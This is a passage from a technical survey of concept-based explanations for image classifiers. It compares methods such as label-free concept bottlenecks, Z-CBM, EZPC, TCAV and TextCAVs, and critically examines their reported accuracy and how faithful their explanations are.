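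Oikarinen and colleagues do not train a general alignment map. CLIP scores every training image for every remaining concept, and a new linear layer learns to reproduce the pattern of those scores from the target network's features. For one concept, let p be the list of CLIP's scores over the training images and q the list of the layer's outputs, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

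(p³ · q³) / (‖p³‖ ‖q³‖)

where the cubes apply to each entry. Cubing makes the images with extreme scores count most: a value of 3 becomes 27, while a value of 1 stays at 1. Without the cubes, this expression would be the ordinary correlation between p and q. The direction that maximises the correlation is the least-squares one, so the layer would learn the same detection direction Aᵀt as Moayeri's map, apart from its length. The practical difference is that Moayeri's map accepts any new phrase after training, whereas a label-free bottleneck has to learn a new set of weights for each added concept.

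A fifth filter removes concepts for which this similarity stays below 0.45 on held-out images. If a concept passes, the network's features can reproduce CLIP's scores for the phrase, including any mistakes. The final layer is again a linear head with an elastic-net penalty, tuned to leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the method with CLIP features on the two CIFAR datasets and with ordinary ResNets on birds, scenes and ImageNet. For comparison, they trained a head directly on the raw features with the same limit on nonzero weights. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

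| Dataset | Concepts | Original model | Sparse head on raw features | Label-free bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.80 | 82.96 | 86.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.10 | 58.34 | 65.13 |
| Birds (CUB) | 211 | 76.70 | 75.96 | 74.31 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 2,202 | 48.56 | 38.46 | 43.68 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.13 | 74.35 | 71.95 |

As far as Oikarinen and colleagues knew in 2023, their ImageNet result was the first for a concept bottleneck at that scale. It also tested text-defined concepts on a ResNet-50 with a thousand classes, a much harder task than RIVAL10. However, the concept layer maps 2,048 features to 4,505 concepts, so if it preserves all the information in the features, a head without a penalty could reproduce the original head exactly. The restriction therefore comes from allowing each class to use only about 30 concepts.

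On three of the five datasets, about 30 concept scores were more useful to the head than the same number of raw features. Each concept score is a weighted sum of all the features, so a head that uses 30 scores can still use information from the whole feature vector.

Oikarinen and colleagues list the post-hoc bottleneck at 59.6% accuracy on birds, 15 points below their label-free bottleneck. But they measured 76.7% for the original bird classifier, while Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported 61.2% for a network of the same type from the same source. Each bottleneck loses about 2.4 points from the accuracy reported for its original classifier. On CIFAR-100, Oikarinen and colleagues list the post-hoc bottleneck with text concepts at 56.0%, but its published accuracy is 60.0%, which reduces the label-free bottleneck's advantage from nine points to five.

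High accuracy also does not show that the filters worked. ImageNet accuracy was 71.89% with the filter for concepts that the layer could not reproduce, and 71.88% without it. Oikarinen and colleagues designed the filters to make the model easier to read and reduce the computation needed to train it, and did not expect them to improve accuracy. They also acknowledge that some distinctions, such as the fine patterns that separate two species of snake, are hard to put into words, and that the method works best where CLIP does. For medical datasets with concept labels, they recommend using those labels.

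Later work adapts this method. For chest x-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) generates concepts with GPT-4o and scores them with a version of CLIP trained on medical images. It then converts each score to present or absent, which limits how much extra information a concept can carry. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) describes SELF-CBM, which also predicts where in the image each concept occurs.

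### LaBo and class-specific concepts

Like the label-free bottleneck, LaBo collects descriptions of each class from a language model. It scores them with CLIP's image encoder, so it has no concept layer to train. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, LaBo performs the same computation as a post-hoc bottleneck, except for the scaling of the scores.

The head can use any concept for any class. Zhang and colleagues object that such a head may recognise a tiger by the jungle behind it. They also found that some of the concepts LaBo weighted most heavily can't be seen in a photograph. For carnations, the top three included "national flower of Spain and Monaco", and for one albatross species, "lays 4-5 eggs per clutch". CLIP assigns a score to any phrase, so such scores can help the head classify images even though they cannot be evidence of what the phrase describes.

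The paper's own model, ALBM, gives each class a separate set of concepts. GPT-4o condenses the language model's descriptions into a common list of attributes, such as colour and beak, and fills in any that are missing for a class. The head then computes the logit for "tiger" only from how well the image matches the tiger's colour, shape and other attributes. ALBM also adds one trained input per attribute to CLIP's image encoder, so that each attribute gets its own image vector.

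On half of ImageNet's classes, with 16 training images per class and a large version of CLIP, ALBM reached 75.0% accuracy and LaBo 71.7%. A linear classifier on the image features reached 78.5%, and matching images to class names, which uses no labelled images, reached 77.2%. Both bottlenecks therefore provided explanations at some loss of accuracy. On birds, ALBM reached 91.9% and the linear classifier 86.4%. ALBM can outperform the linear classifier because its added inputs produce new image features.

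Using only class-specific concepts doesn't guarantee that they are good. ALBM's most heavily weighted concept for the Boeing 727-200 begins "a variant of the Boeing 727 series", which nearly names the class. The jungle may still affect the score for a tiger's stripes, because CLIP computes that score from the whole image. A bottleneck with no jungle concept for tigers also can't show whether an existing classifier relies on the jungle.

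### Bottlenecks with fewer concepts

A bank of thousands of phrases is hard to check by hand. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts instead with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct features by combining a few entries from a long list of learned patterns. The patterns have no names at first. A conventional classifier trained on the same features is the teacher. Each round, the method finds images where the bottleneck's scores explain the teacher's output poorly, locates the regions that affect the teacher's output but not the bottleneck's, and adds the pattern that best accounts for the remaining difference.

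Across six image datasets, this procedure selected 145 concepts on average, and the resulting bottlenecks were 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. On all but one dataset, they used fewer concepts than each of four earlier methods, including the label-free bottleneck. Skin lesions were the hardest case, needing 135 concepts to reach 90% of the bottleneck's full accuracy. The final head can also stop before using every concept, once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to identify one photograph of a gorilla with over 90% confidence, and 14 to reach 95% on one of an ice bear.

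The datasets had between 7 and 102 classes, so these results do not replace the label-free results on all of ImageNet. The concepts are also not text-defined, because an automated system names each pattern after it is selected. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen. With a text-defined bank, a user can decide in advance which concepts to include, but the network's features may not match the user's vocabulary.

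### Which model the weights explain

In all these bottlenecks, a concept's contribution to a class's logit is its score multiplied by its weight for that class. The contributions and a constant add up exactly to the logit, so they are faithful to the new classifier. They do not explain how the frozen network produced the features behind the scores, and Oikarinen and colleagues call that part of their model mostly a black box.

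Post-hoc and label-free bottlenecks train a new head without requiring it to match the original model's predictions, unlike bottlenecks designed to keep the original head. In some experiments, there was no deployed original classifier to explain. For example, the RIVAL10 bottleneck replaces the thousand-class head of a ResNet-50 with a ten-class head.

Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models behave alike. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 has an accuracy of 76.13% and its label-free bottleneck 71.95%, so the two could disagree on anywhere from 4% to 52% of images. The upper end is unlikely because they share features, but finding the actual rate would require comparing their predictions directly.

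The new head and the original head may agree on every zebra for different reasons. Suppose nearly all the zebra photographs show both stripes and grassland, and the original head uses both. If "striped" is enough on its own, the penalty pushes the new head's weight on "grassland" toward zero. A zero weight correctly describes the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the ResNet-50 makes no use of grassland.

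The residual predictor weakens the explanation further, because the concept contributions no longer add up to the hybrid's logit. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that adding the residual leaves the concept weights the same, but a concept's net effect may change. Suppose "water" has a weight of 2 for the class "ship". Adding the concept vector c to an image's features raises the "water" score by 1, which raises the bottleneck's logit by 2 if we ignore the other concepts. If r · c is −1.5 for the same class, the hybrid's logit rises by only 0.5, a quarter of the displayed weight.

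Yuksekgonul and colleagues defend the hybrid by showing that the residual mostly changes predictions the bottleneck is unsure about, and that these changes correct mistakes. They ran this analysis on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with concepts from labelled images. It supports the hybrid as a classifier, but the concepts cannot explain the corrected predictions, because on their own they favoured a wrong class. With text concepts on CIFAR-100, the residual raised accuracy from 60.0% to 69.1%, so it must have corrected at least 9 of every 100 test predictions. A hybrid could reveal such cases by listing the residual's contribution beside those of the concepts for every prediction.

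## Predicting classes from concepts without labelled images

A class head trained on labelled photographs learns that a high score for "striped" counts towards "zebra" and against "horse". Without labels, CLIP can still score any image for stripes, but nothing connects that score to a class. Researchers have used text to make the connection, either by having a language model list the visual features of each class or by using CLIP's text encoder to measure how close a concept's phrase is to a class name.

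Training on class labels greatly improves accuracy. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared several methods on 12 datasets with a CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder. Matching images to class names averaged 53.73% accuracy, compared with 74.87% for the label-free bottleneck, whose head trains on class labels, and 78.98% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features. On satellite images, name matching reached 35.54% and the linear classifier 92.99%. A bottleneck built without labelled images is therefore mainly useful for classes that have none, and is most fairly compared with CLIP's own name matching.

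### Averaging over descriptions

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, ask GPT-3 which features are useful for recognising a class in a photo. The answers usually cover colours, shapes, parts, counts and relationships between parts. GPT-3 was trained only on text, but that text includes many descriptions by people who had seen the things they described. CLIP then scores an image against each description, and the predicted class is the one whose descriptions have the highest average score.

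Viewed as a concept bottleneck, this method gives each class equal weights on its own descriptions and zero weights on those of other classes. The language model in effect sets the class head's weights by writing the descriptions. The head is easy to interpret, but it cannot give stripes more weight than hooves or count any feature as evidence against a class.

The descriptions may also contribute less than they appear to. Roth et al. found that random words can do about as well, and *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) lists random strings among the descriptors that improve accuracy. A random string can't distinguish a tiger from a fire engine, so it can only help if the class name appears alongside it. Averaging several slightly different phrases that contain the class name probably gives a more stable class vector. Averaging CLIP's prompt templates raises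 accuracy in much the same way. Real descriptions would benefit from this averaging too, even if CLIP ignored what they describe.

Averaging over prompts probably doesn't explain the whole gain. CuPL, a later method, uses a language model to write customised prompts for each class. In *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026), CuPL averaged 71.65% accuracy over 11 datasets, against 69.69% for plain name matching. Its accuracy was seven points higher on satellite images, more than five points higher on textures, and slightly lower on skin lesions. Averaging alone would not obviously favour satellite images so strongly, but the comparison has no random-word control, so it doesn't show how much the content of the prompts added. Scoring the descriptions without the class names would test more directly whether CLIP recognises the features they mention.

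### Rebuilding the image vector from phrases

Another group of methods keeps the class names as they are and represents the image with phrases. These methods choose phrases and weights so that the weighted sum of the phrases' text vectors approximates the image's CLIP vector. They then predict the class whose name has the text vector closest to this sum.

SpLiCE (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) produces such a weighted list for each image. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) object that it is slow because it has to solve a new optimisation problem for every image. They measured 339 milliseconds per image for SpLiCE, against about 6 for CLIP alone.

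Z-CBM, a zero-shot bottleneck by Yamaguchi and colleagues, applies the idea to a far larger concept bank. They extracted about 20 million noun phrases from four collections of image captions, then cut these to about 5 million with filters adapted from the label-free bottleneck. The filter that removes phrases resembling class names is optional in Z-CBM.

For each image, Z-CBM retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose text vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the image vector e. With c_i for the vector of the i-th phrase, it then finds the weights w_i that minimise

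‖e − Σ_i w_i c_i‖² + λ Σ_i |w_i|

This is a standard method called the lasso. The first term measures how badly the weighted phrases reproduce the image vector, and the second drives many weights to exactly zero. The penalty also discourages the model from spreading weight over near-synonyms, which the retrieval step returns in large numbers. Finally, Z-CBM compares the rebuilt vector with the text vector t_k of "a photo of" each class k. Leaving out the division by vector lengths, which doesn't affect the ranking if the class vectors all have length 1, the score of class k is

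(Σ_i w_i c_i) · t_k = Σ_i w_i (c_i · t_k)

Concept i is linked to class k by c_i · t_k, the similarity between their texts. Suppose an image has weights of 0.5 on "black and white stripes" and 0.3 on "dry grassland". If these concepts have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 to "zebra", and 0.7 and 0.6 to "horse", then zebra scores 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58 and horse scores 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.53. Grassland adds 0.18 to both scores, so the difference comes entirely from stripes.

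No step requires training on the target dataset, and a user can add or delete phrases before the final comparison. Each image takes about 55 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on the lasso.

### What Z-CBM's accuracy measures

Z-CBM's reported average accuracy over the 12 datasets was 54.28%, slightly above CLIP's 53.73%. The accuracies reported for the individual datasets average 54.52%, which still makes the gain less than one point. Z-CBM did better than CLIP on ten datasets and worse on the bird and car datasets.

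Yamaguchi and colleagues had not expected any gain. They suggest that it comes from the modality gap, since a vector rebuilt from text lies closer to the class names than the original image vector does. By their measure, rebuilding halved the distance. On ImageNet, Z-CBM raised accuracy by 0.8 points with ViT-B/32 but lowered it by 0.8 points with a much larger encoder, OpenCLIP's ViT-G/14, which had started at 79.03%.

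The concept bank's content mattered more than its size. With about 4,000 concepts that GPT-3 generated from ImageNet's class names, Z-CBM reached 59.18% on ImageNet, below CLIP's 61.88%. With 186,000 phrases from one caption collection, less than 4% of the size of the full bank, it reached 62.38%. Using all 5 million concepts raised that only to 62.70%.

These accuracies cannot show that the phrases are right. If the rebuilt vector equalled the image vector exactly, every prediction would match CLIP's, whatever phrases were used. ViT-B/32 produces vectors of 512 numbers, so any 512 phrases with linearly independent vectors can rebuild any image vector exactly, and Z-CBM has 2,048 phrases to choose from. Only the retrieval step and the penalty favour phrases that describe the picture. The penalty is fairly mild, since the rule for setting λ required more than 10% of the weights to be nonzero,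 or more than 200 phrases per image.

In a separate test on birds, Yamaguchi and colleagues measured concept accuracy after replacing the bank with the dataset's 312 annotated attributes. Z-CBM reached 60.49%, compared with 71.61% for a bottleneck trained on the attribute labels and 45.61% for CDM, a CLIP-based bottleneck trained on the target data. That is a good result for a method with no training. But the supervised model's accuracy is far below the 97% that Koh and colleagues obtained on 112 cleaned-up bird attributes, so these percentages are better for ranking the three models than for judging how far to trust any one concept. The test also does not show how well Z-CBM chooses among 5 million phrases.

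For the full bank, they used SigLIP to measure how well each image matched its ten most heavily weighted phrases. Z-CBM averaged 0.631 and the label-free bottleneck 0.549. This advantage seems to come from the bank, because when both methods used the GPT-3 concepts on ImageNet, Z-CBM scored 0.541 and the label-free bottleneck 0.590.

The weights are also easy to misread. Z-CBM correctly identified the breed in a photograph of a West Highland white terrier. Its positive phrases included "white wheaten dog", "modern sofa" and "cosy doggy jumper", but the largest weight, on "maltese dog terrier", was negative. Z-CBM had retrieved that phrase because its vector was among the most similar to the image's. The negative weight means only that subtracting some of that vector improved the fit once the other phrases were in the sum, not that the dog lacks the features of a Maltese.

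### Phrases drawn from the dataset

PCBM-ReD, Gong and colleagues' method, derives its phrases from the target dataset's unlabelled images. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the CLIP vectors of the training images and finds the images that activate each learned pattern most strongly. A vision-language model describes those images, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate phrases. The language model also rates each phrase from 1 to 10 for how useful and visible it is, with instructions to avoid shortcuts such as backgrounds. Only phrases rated above 6 move to the next stage.

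A greedy algorithm then builds the bank. At each step it adds the phrase that most reduces the error in reconstructing a sample of images, and it discards any phrase that is a linear combination of those already chosen. For a new image, orthogonal matching pursuit finds the weights, and the method discards the part of the image vector that the phrases don't reproduce. The model needs no labels if class-name vectors are used as the head.

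With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, PCBM-ReD averaged 69.73% over 11 datasets and CLIP averaged 69.69%. They differed by at most 0.3 points on each dataset. This agreement follows almost directly from the settings. ViT-L/14 vectors have 768 entries, so a bank of linearly independent phrases can't hold more than 768, and Gong and colleagues allow at least 650 nonzero weights per image. With that many weights, the rebuilt vector can be nearly identical to the original.

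An explanation with 650 terms is also hard to call sparse. In the user study, 39 volunteers rated the top concepts for correctly classified images and mostly preferred PCBM-ReD's to LaBo's, though not for food. The ratings support the quality of those few phrases, but they don't cover the hundreds of smaller terms that make up the rest of the image vector.

### EZPC: concept scores for images and class names

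Ozdemir and colleagues avoid solving a separate problem for each image. Their method, EZPC, learns one matrix A (unrelated to the alignment map of the same letter) with a column for each concept. Let v be an image's CLIP vector and t a class name's, both written as rows of length 1. The image's concept scores are vA, and the class name's are tA. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives each concept's contribution, and the class logit is the sum of the contributions:

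logit = Σ_j (vA)_j (tA)_j = v A Aᵀ tᵀ

A concept contributes strongly when both the image and the class name score high on it. An unseen class needs only a name, because the same matrix supplies its concept scores.

The columns of A start as the text vectors of the label-free bottleneck's GPT-3 concepts, which number 4,751 for ImageNet. Training then adjusts A to reduce the sum of two losses. The matching loss is the average squared difference between A and the original text vectors, and it keeps each column near its phrase. The reconstruction loss, weighted by λ, compares the class probabilities from the concept logits with those from CLIP's name matching. Training uses photographs from 80% of a dataset's classes but needs no class labels, because CLIP's predictions serve as the target.

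EZPC adds about 0.1 milliseconds per image to CLIP. Its predictions match CLIP's on 92.92% of images in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, but on only 72.37% of images in the full dataset. More than a quarter of EZPC's explanations on full ImageNet therefore explain a prediction that CLIP did not make.

### Why accuracy cannot check the names

The logit depends on A only through the product A Aᵀ. If A Aᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix, aI, the logit becomes a(v · t). This is CLIP's own similarity multiplied by a constant, so every prediction is the same as CLIP's. Many sets of columns satisfy this condition, including ones unrelated to any phrase.

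A similar argument holds for any A. Shuffling the phrases among the columns changes every explanation but no prediction. Rotating the concept scores, by replacing A with AR where R Rᵀ = I, changes the columns but not A Aᵀ. The reconstruction loss is the same for all these alternatives, so the matching loss has to keep each phrase tied to its column.

The learned matrix is not close to a multiple of the identity, because its columns point in similar directions (their average pairwise cosine is 0.746). However, EZPC only needs to preserve the differences between class logits for the images and classes it is used on. A part of A Aᵀ that raises every class's logit equally does not change these differences.

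With the untrained matrix, that part is not equal. On ImageNet-100, this matrix scored 1.3% on the 80 classes reserved for training and 0% on the other 20. A model that gave the same one of the 80 classes for every image would get the same scores, since 1/80 is 1.25%. The original text vectors have an average cosine of 0.692 with one another, so they share a large common component. The class name that best matches this component probably scores highest almost regardless of the image.

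Ozdemir and colleagues varied λ on ImageNet-100 and reported the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on the 80 classes and one on the other 20. The model could answer with any of the 100 class names. CLIP itself scores 0.693.

| Weight on reconstruction (λ) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.358 |
| 0.1 | 0.630 |
| 1 | 0.682 |
| 10 | 0.695 |
| 100 | 0.692 |
| Reconstruction loss alone | 0.693 |

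Accuracy recovers fully when nothing ties the columns to their phrases, but the explanations get worse as it recovers. At λ = 1 the top concepts mostly suit the image, while at λ = 100 some are unrelated to it. This is expected from the algebra, and it means that tuning λ for accuracy would make the explanations worse.

They chose λ = 1 for most datasets. Even at this setting, the average cosine between a column and its own phrase is only 0.651. They take this as evidence that the columns have kept their meaning, but 0.651 is not high, since two different phrases in the original bank have an average cosine of 0.692. A better test is whether each column is closer to its own phrase than to the others.

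Images provide better evidence. The photographs that score highest for "large wings" show birds, and those that score highest for "large buildings" show architecture. The heatmap for "a blue-gray body" peaked on the bird in 96.7% of indigo bunting photographs, compared with 1.7% for "a red face". This suggests that at least some columns have kept their meaning, though the heatmap test covered only one species and two phrases.

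Other explanations were wrong, such as "a pack of dholes" for the cardinal, a red bird. Photographs of the sea produced "a hammock", though none was visible. The class name's score is one factor in each contribution, so a phrase associated with the word "sea" can rank high even if it matches the picture poorly.

Ozdemir and colleagues also removed the ten largest contributions from each prediction's logit, which changed the predicted class for 16.9% of images. Removing ten random contributions changed it for 1.4%. The test shows that the ranking of contributions is correct for EZPC's own arithmetic, but they go too far in presenting it as evidence that CLIP uses these concepts causally. The logit is a sum, so removing its largest terms is bound to lower it more than removing random ones, and the result would be identical if the phrases were shuffled among the columns.

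### Conflicting results for Z-CBM

The same paper compares EZPC with CLIP, Z-CBM and SpLiCE, using CLIP's RN50 encoder, a modified ResNet-50. The figures are again harmonic means.

| Dataset | CLIP | Z-CBM | SpLiCE | EZPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.365 | 0.270 | 0.403 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.682 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.474 | 0.189 | 0.070 | 0.465 |
| ImageNet | 0.530 | 0.462 | 0.300 | 0.481 |
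| Scenes (Places365) | 0.362 | 0.357 | 0.282 | 0.352 |

Here Z-CBM scores below CLIP on all five datasets, by nearly 11 points on ImageNet-100 and 28 on birds. In the paper by Yamaguchi and colleagues, it scored 0.8 points above CLIP on ImageNet and level with it on birds.

Little of this is due to the harmonic mean. Neither CLIP nor Z-CBM trains on the 80% of classes that EZPC uses, so the division into two groups doesn't reflect any difference in their training. On ImageNet, Z-CBM is more than six points behind CLIP in both groups.

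The concept bank is a likelier cause. Ozdemir and colleagues ran the official code with its default settings but do not specify which bank Z-CBM used. If it was the GPT-3 list that EZPC used, a loss would be expected, because that list lowered Z-CBM's ImageNet score by 2.7 points in Yamaguchi's own test. The loss could be larger for birds. A bank of 5 million caption phrases may well include species names, and a photograph of an indigo bunting is easy to rebuild if "indigo bunting" is on the list. General phrases about beaks and plumage would leave out much of what distinguishes 200 species.

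The encoder could also matter. RN50's vectors have 1,024 entries, twice as many as ViT-B/32's, and the lasso has to reproduce all of them. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose their default λ for ViT-B/32, and the same penalty may discard too much with another encoder. A fair comparison would use the same bank for both methods and retune the penalty for RN50.

Until someone runs that experiment, neither set of results can be assumed to hold for Z-CBM in general. Its accuracy depends on how fully the available phrases can reconstruct an image vector, which varies with the bank, the penalty and the encoder. This problem affects EZPC less because it trains its columns to preserve CLIP's predictions. Unlike Z-CBM, EZPC also benefits from training images of most of the test classes. In a stricter test, Ozdemir and colleagues trained EZPC on ImageNet-100 and applied it to other datasets. Even without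 training images from those datasets, it stayed close to CLIP, reaching 36.3% on CIFAR-100 against CLIP's 38.7%, and 46.1% on birds against 47.1%.

EZPC's accuracy also depends on the number of concepts. With 250 randomly chosen concepts, it agreed with CLIP on 69% of ImageNet-100 images, with 1,000 on 89%, and with all 4,751 on 93%. With fewer than 1,024 concepts, A has too few columns to span RN50's 1,024-dimensional space, so A Aᵀ can't be a multiple of the identity. Most of the improvement came before that point.

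### Zero-shot classes from other encoders

These methods all start from a CLIP image vector, but an alignment map can produce a substitute from the features of a network trained without text. Moayeri and colleagues tested how much class information the mapping preserves by matching mapped features to class names encoded with the text encoder of CLIP ViT-B/16. Their image encoders were trained only on ImageNet photographs and had about 25 million parameters, compared with about 80 million for the CLIP model.

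Vision transformers trained without labels scored 85% at sorting ImageNet photographs into 17 broad groups, such as salamanders, turtles and lizards. Some encoders also beat CLIP on photographs unlike those in ImageNet. The results suggest that the features separate many categories the network was not trained to name.

Most encoders also named colours more accurately than CLIP, so Moayeri and colleagues infer that CLIP may be less sensitive to colour. Their test had 11 images, each a patch of a single colour, so one wrong answer lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points. The encoders recognised textures and simple shapes far more often than chance.

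Most of the networks did only marginally better than guessing on both handwritten digits and house numbers. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes to its input did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits, but still far worse than CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the networks may not have learned what distinguishes one digit from another, since this would be of little use for ImageNet.

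The alignment map is another possible cause of the failure. It too was trained on ImageNet photographs, and such a map can lose information that the encoder has, as Shipard and colleagues found with car models. Retraining Moayeri's maps on unlabelled digits would help show which part failed. So would training a linear classifier on the encoder's own features, since high accuracy would mean that those features already separate the digits.

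Mapped features lie in CLIP's space, so an analyst could also pass them to Z-CBM or EZPC. This would give a ResNet-50 a concept bottleneck for new classes without labelled images of them. The bottleneck could not use any information lost in the mapping, and CLIP's text encoder would replace the ResNet-50's class head.

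## Measuring what an existing network responds to

A concept bottleneck built on a ResNet-50 gives the network a new class head. To study the original head, an analyst can keep every weight fixed and measure how the zebra logit changes with a small step towards "striped".

### Concept sensitivity

Write z_k(f) for the logit of class k as a function of the features f. The gradient ∇z_k(f) has one entry per feature, which is the rate at which the logit rises with that feature. For a concept vector v, the concept sensitivity is the directional derivative

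S = lim (ε → 0) [z_k(f + εv) − z_k(f)] / ε = ∇z_k(f) · v

Suppose a network has two features, the gradient of its zebra logit is (3, −1), and the vector for "striped" is (0.8, 0.6). Then S = 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8, so a step of 0.1 along the vector raises the logit by about 0.18. A negative S would mean that the step lowers the logit. Kim and colleagues scale the vector to length 1, because doubling its length would double S.

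Saliency maps, an older explanation method, propagate the same gradient back to the pixels and highlight those that affect the logit most. Concept sensitivity instead gives one number per concept, and an analyst can compute it at any layer of the network.

### The TCAV score

At most layers the gradient differs from image to image, so each image in a class has its own sensitivity S. Kim and colleagues summarize these values in one number with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). The TCAV score is the fraction of a class's images for which S is above zero. If 180 of 200 zebra images have a positive sensitivity to stripes, the score is 0.9.

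To test significance, Kim and colleagues compute a score in each of the roughly 500 runs, using fresh random images each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. A meaningless concept should average 0.5 because swapping two randomly drawn sets of images would reverse v and the sign of every sensitivity, so positive and negative signs would balance on average.

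The test has a weakness, though, because all 500 runs share the same concept images. Thirty photographs picked at random may contain more grass than usual, and every vector built from them will point partly towards grass. The vectors' scores can average well away from 0.5, and with 500 runs even a small deviation is statistically significant. A stricter control would build vectors from many random "concept" sets and compare the real concept's scores with theirs. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) plots the average score of random vectors beside each concept's score, and *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the concept images as a random sample too.

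Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, as expected. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", although neither network had been trained on gender labels. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score for zebras, but the significance test rejected it.

The TCAV paper also describes an experiment with a known answer. Four networks were trained on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and the share of wrong captions differed between networks. Testing each network on photographs without captions showed whether it had relied on the picture or the words. All the networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, while for cucumbers the balance varied with the share of wrong captions. The TCAV scores matched both patterns.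 When 50 people tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, they were right 52% of the time, and guessing would have made them right 50% of the time.

In a medical test, a network that graded diabetic eye disease often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The network's high score at level 1 for one type of aneurysm, which doctors associate with a higher level, helped to explain the error.

### TextCAVs

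In TextCAVs, the method of Nicolson and colleagues, the concept vector is h(t), the text vector mapped into the target network's space.

They compute the derivative at the penultimate layer, where only the linear class head remains. There the logit is z_k = w_k · f + b_k, so its gradient is w_k for every image, and

S = w_k · h(t)

Nicolson and colleagues obtain the gradient by feeding the network an image of zeros, but any image would do. Once h exists, ranking 5,000 phrases for five classes takes 5,000 passes through the text encoder and 25,000 dot products. A user can type in a new phrase and see where it ranks almost at once.

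The TCAV score is not useful at this layer because all images have the same sensitivity, so the fraction with a positive value is always 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues therefore rank phrases by the sensitivity S itself. Their formula does not scale h(t) to length 1, so a phrase can rank high partly because its vector is long.

In networks that use softmax, the ranking can also depend on something that doesn't affect the predictions. Adding the same vector u to every class's weights changes all the logits of an image by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But it changes S by u · h(t), which differs between phrases and can reorder them. Subtracting the average weight vector over all classes from w_k removes this dependence on u. The correction will often be small, since the usual penalty on large weights during training pushes that average towards zero.

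Because the method uses only text and weights, it cannot explain the network's output for a single image. The sensitivity of "zebra" to "striped" is the same for a photograph of a zebra, a fire engine or a blank wall. If the network misclassifies a horse as a zebra, the method can show which directions favour "zebra" in general, but not which of them the horse's features contained.

The gradient would vary between images if it were taken at an early enough layer. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 has 100,352 outputs, which the network averages over positions to get its 2,048 features. Averaging is linear, so the gradient with respect to those outputs is still the same for every image. One step earlier, the network sets negative values to zero. A small change to a negative value has no effect on the result, so from that step back the gradient depends on which entries the image activates.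 The analyst would then need a sample of images to summarise the sensitivities.

Earlier layers may be better for some concepts. In Kim's experiments, texture concepts such as "striped" already influenced the zebra class in earlier layers of GoogLeNet. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also notes that the best layer depends on the concept and the architecture. But for text-defined concepts, h would have to predict a far longer vector that includes where in the picture the concept appears, and a phrase like "striped" doesn't specify a location. Nicolson and colleagues leave other layers to future work.

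### ImageNet classes and hidden triggers

Nicolson and colleagues first examined a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They trained the maps on a fifth of the ImageNet training images. A language model generated the concepts, much as for a label-free bottleneck, but they kept only phrases of one or two words.

For each class that Nicolson and colleagues show, the ten highest-ranked phrases are all related to the class. The phrases for "bullfrog" include "green frog", "boreal toad" and "snapping turtle", and those for "cellphone" include "mp3 player" and "walkman". Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations are reliable. It shows that h maps phrases to roughly the right region, but most of the phrases name similar animals or objects instead of properties, so they reveal little about which features of a bullfrog the network responds to. Ranking phrases by their similarity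 to the word "bullfrog", without using the network, might produce much the same list.

A competition at the Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning Conference provided a harder test. The organisers had implanted trojans, faults that make a network misbehave when a certain trigger is present, in ImageNet networks, and entrants had to identify the triggers. TextCAVs came third, and its users identified all four of the trojans that the organisers had kept secret. Text similarity alone could not have revealed these, because the connection between trigger and class existed only in the network. The result also depended on the users' choice of which phrases to try.

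### A planted bias in chest x-rays

Nicolson and colleagues then deliberately introduced a fault. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest x-rays with written reports, to predict four conditions and a fifth label, "no finding". A program had extracted the labels for the 368,945 training images from the reports, and a radiologist had labelled the 1,012 test images.

One of the conditions was atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The training set for a second, biased network excluded every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. Every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device, so the network could identify the condition by detecting devices. Devices are easy to see, and a separate network trained to detect them reached an AUROC of 0.92.

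They used 5,000 random sentences from the findings and impressions in the reports as concepts. The vision-language model was BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images. For each class, they ranked the sentences by sensitivity and labelled the top 50 by hand as related or unrelated. A sentence counted as related if it named the condition or implied it. For example, "bilateral parenchymal opacities" implies fluid in the lungs.

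| Class | AUROC, standard network | AUROC, biased network | Related sentences in top 50, standard | Related sentences in top 50, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.87 | 0.85 | 74% | 76% |
| Atelectasis | 0.73 | 0.68 | 56% | 4% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 94% | 90% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 90% | 80% |
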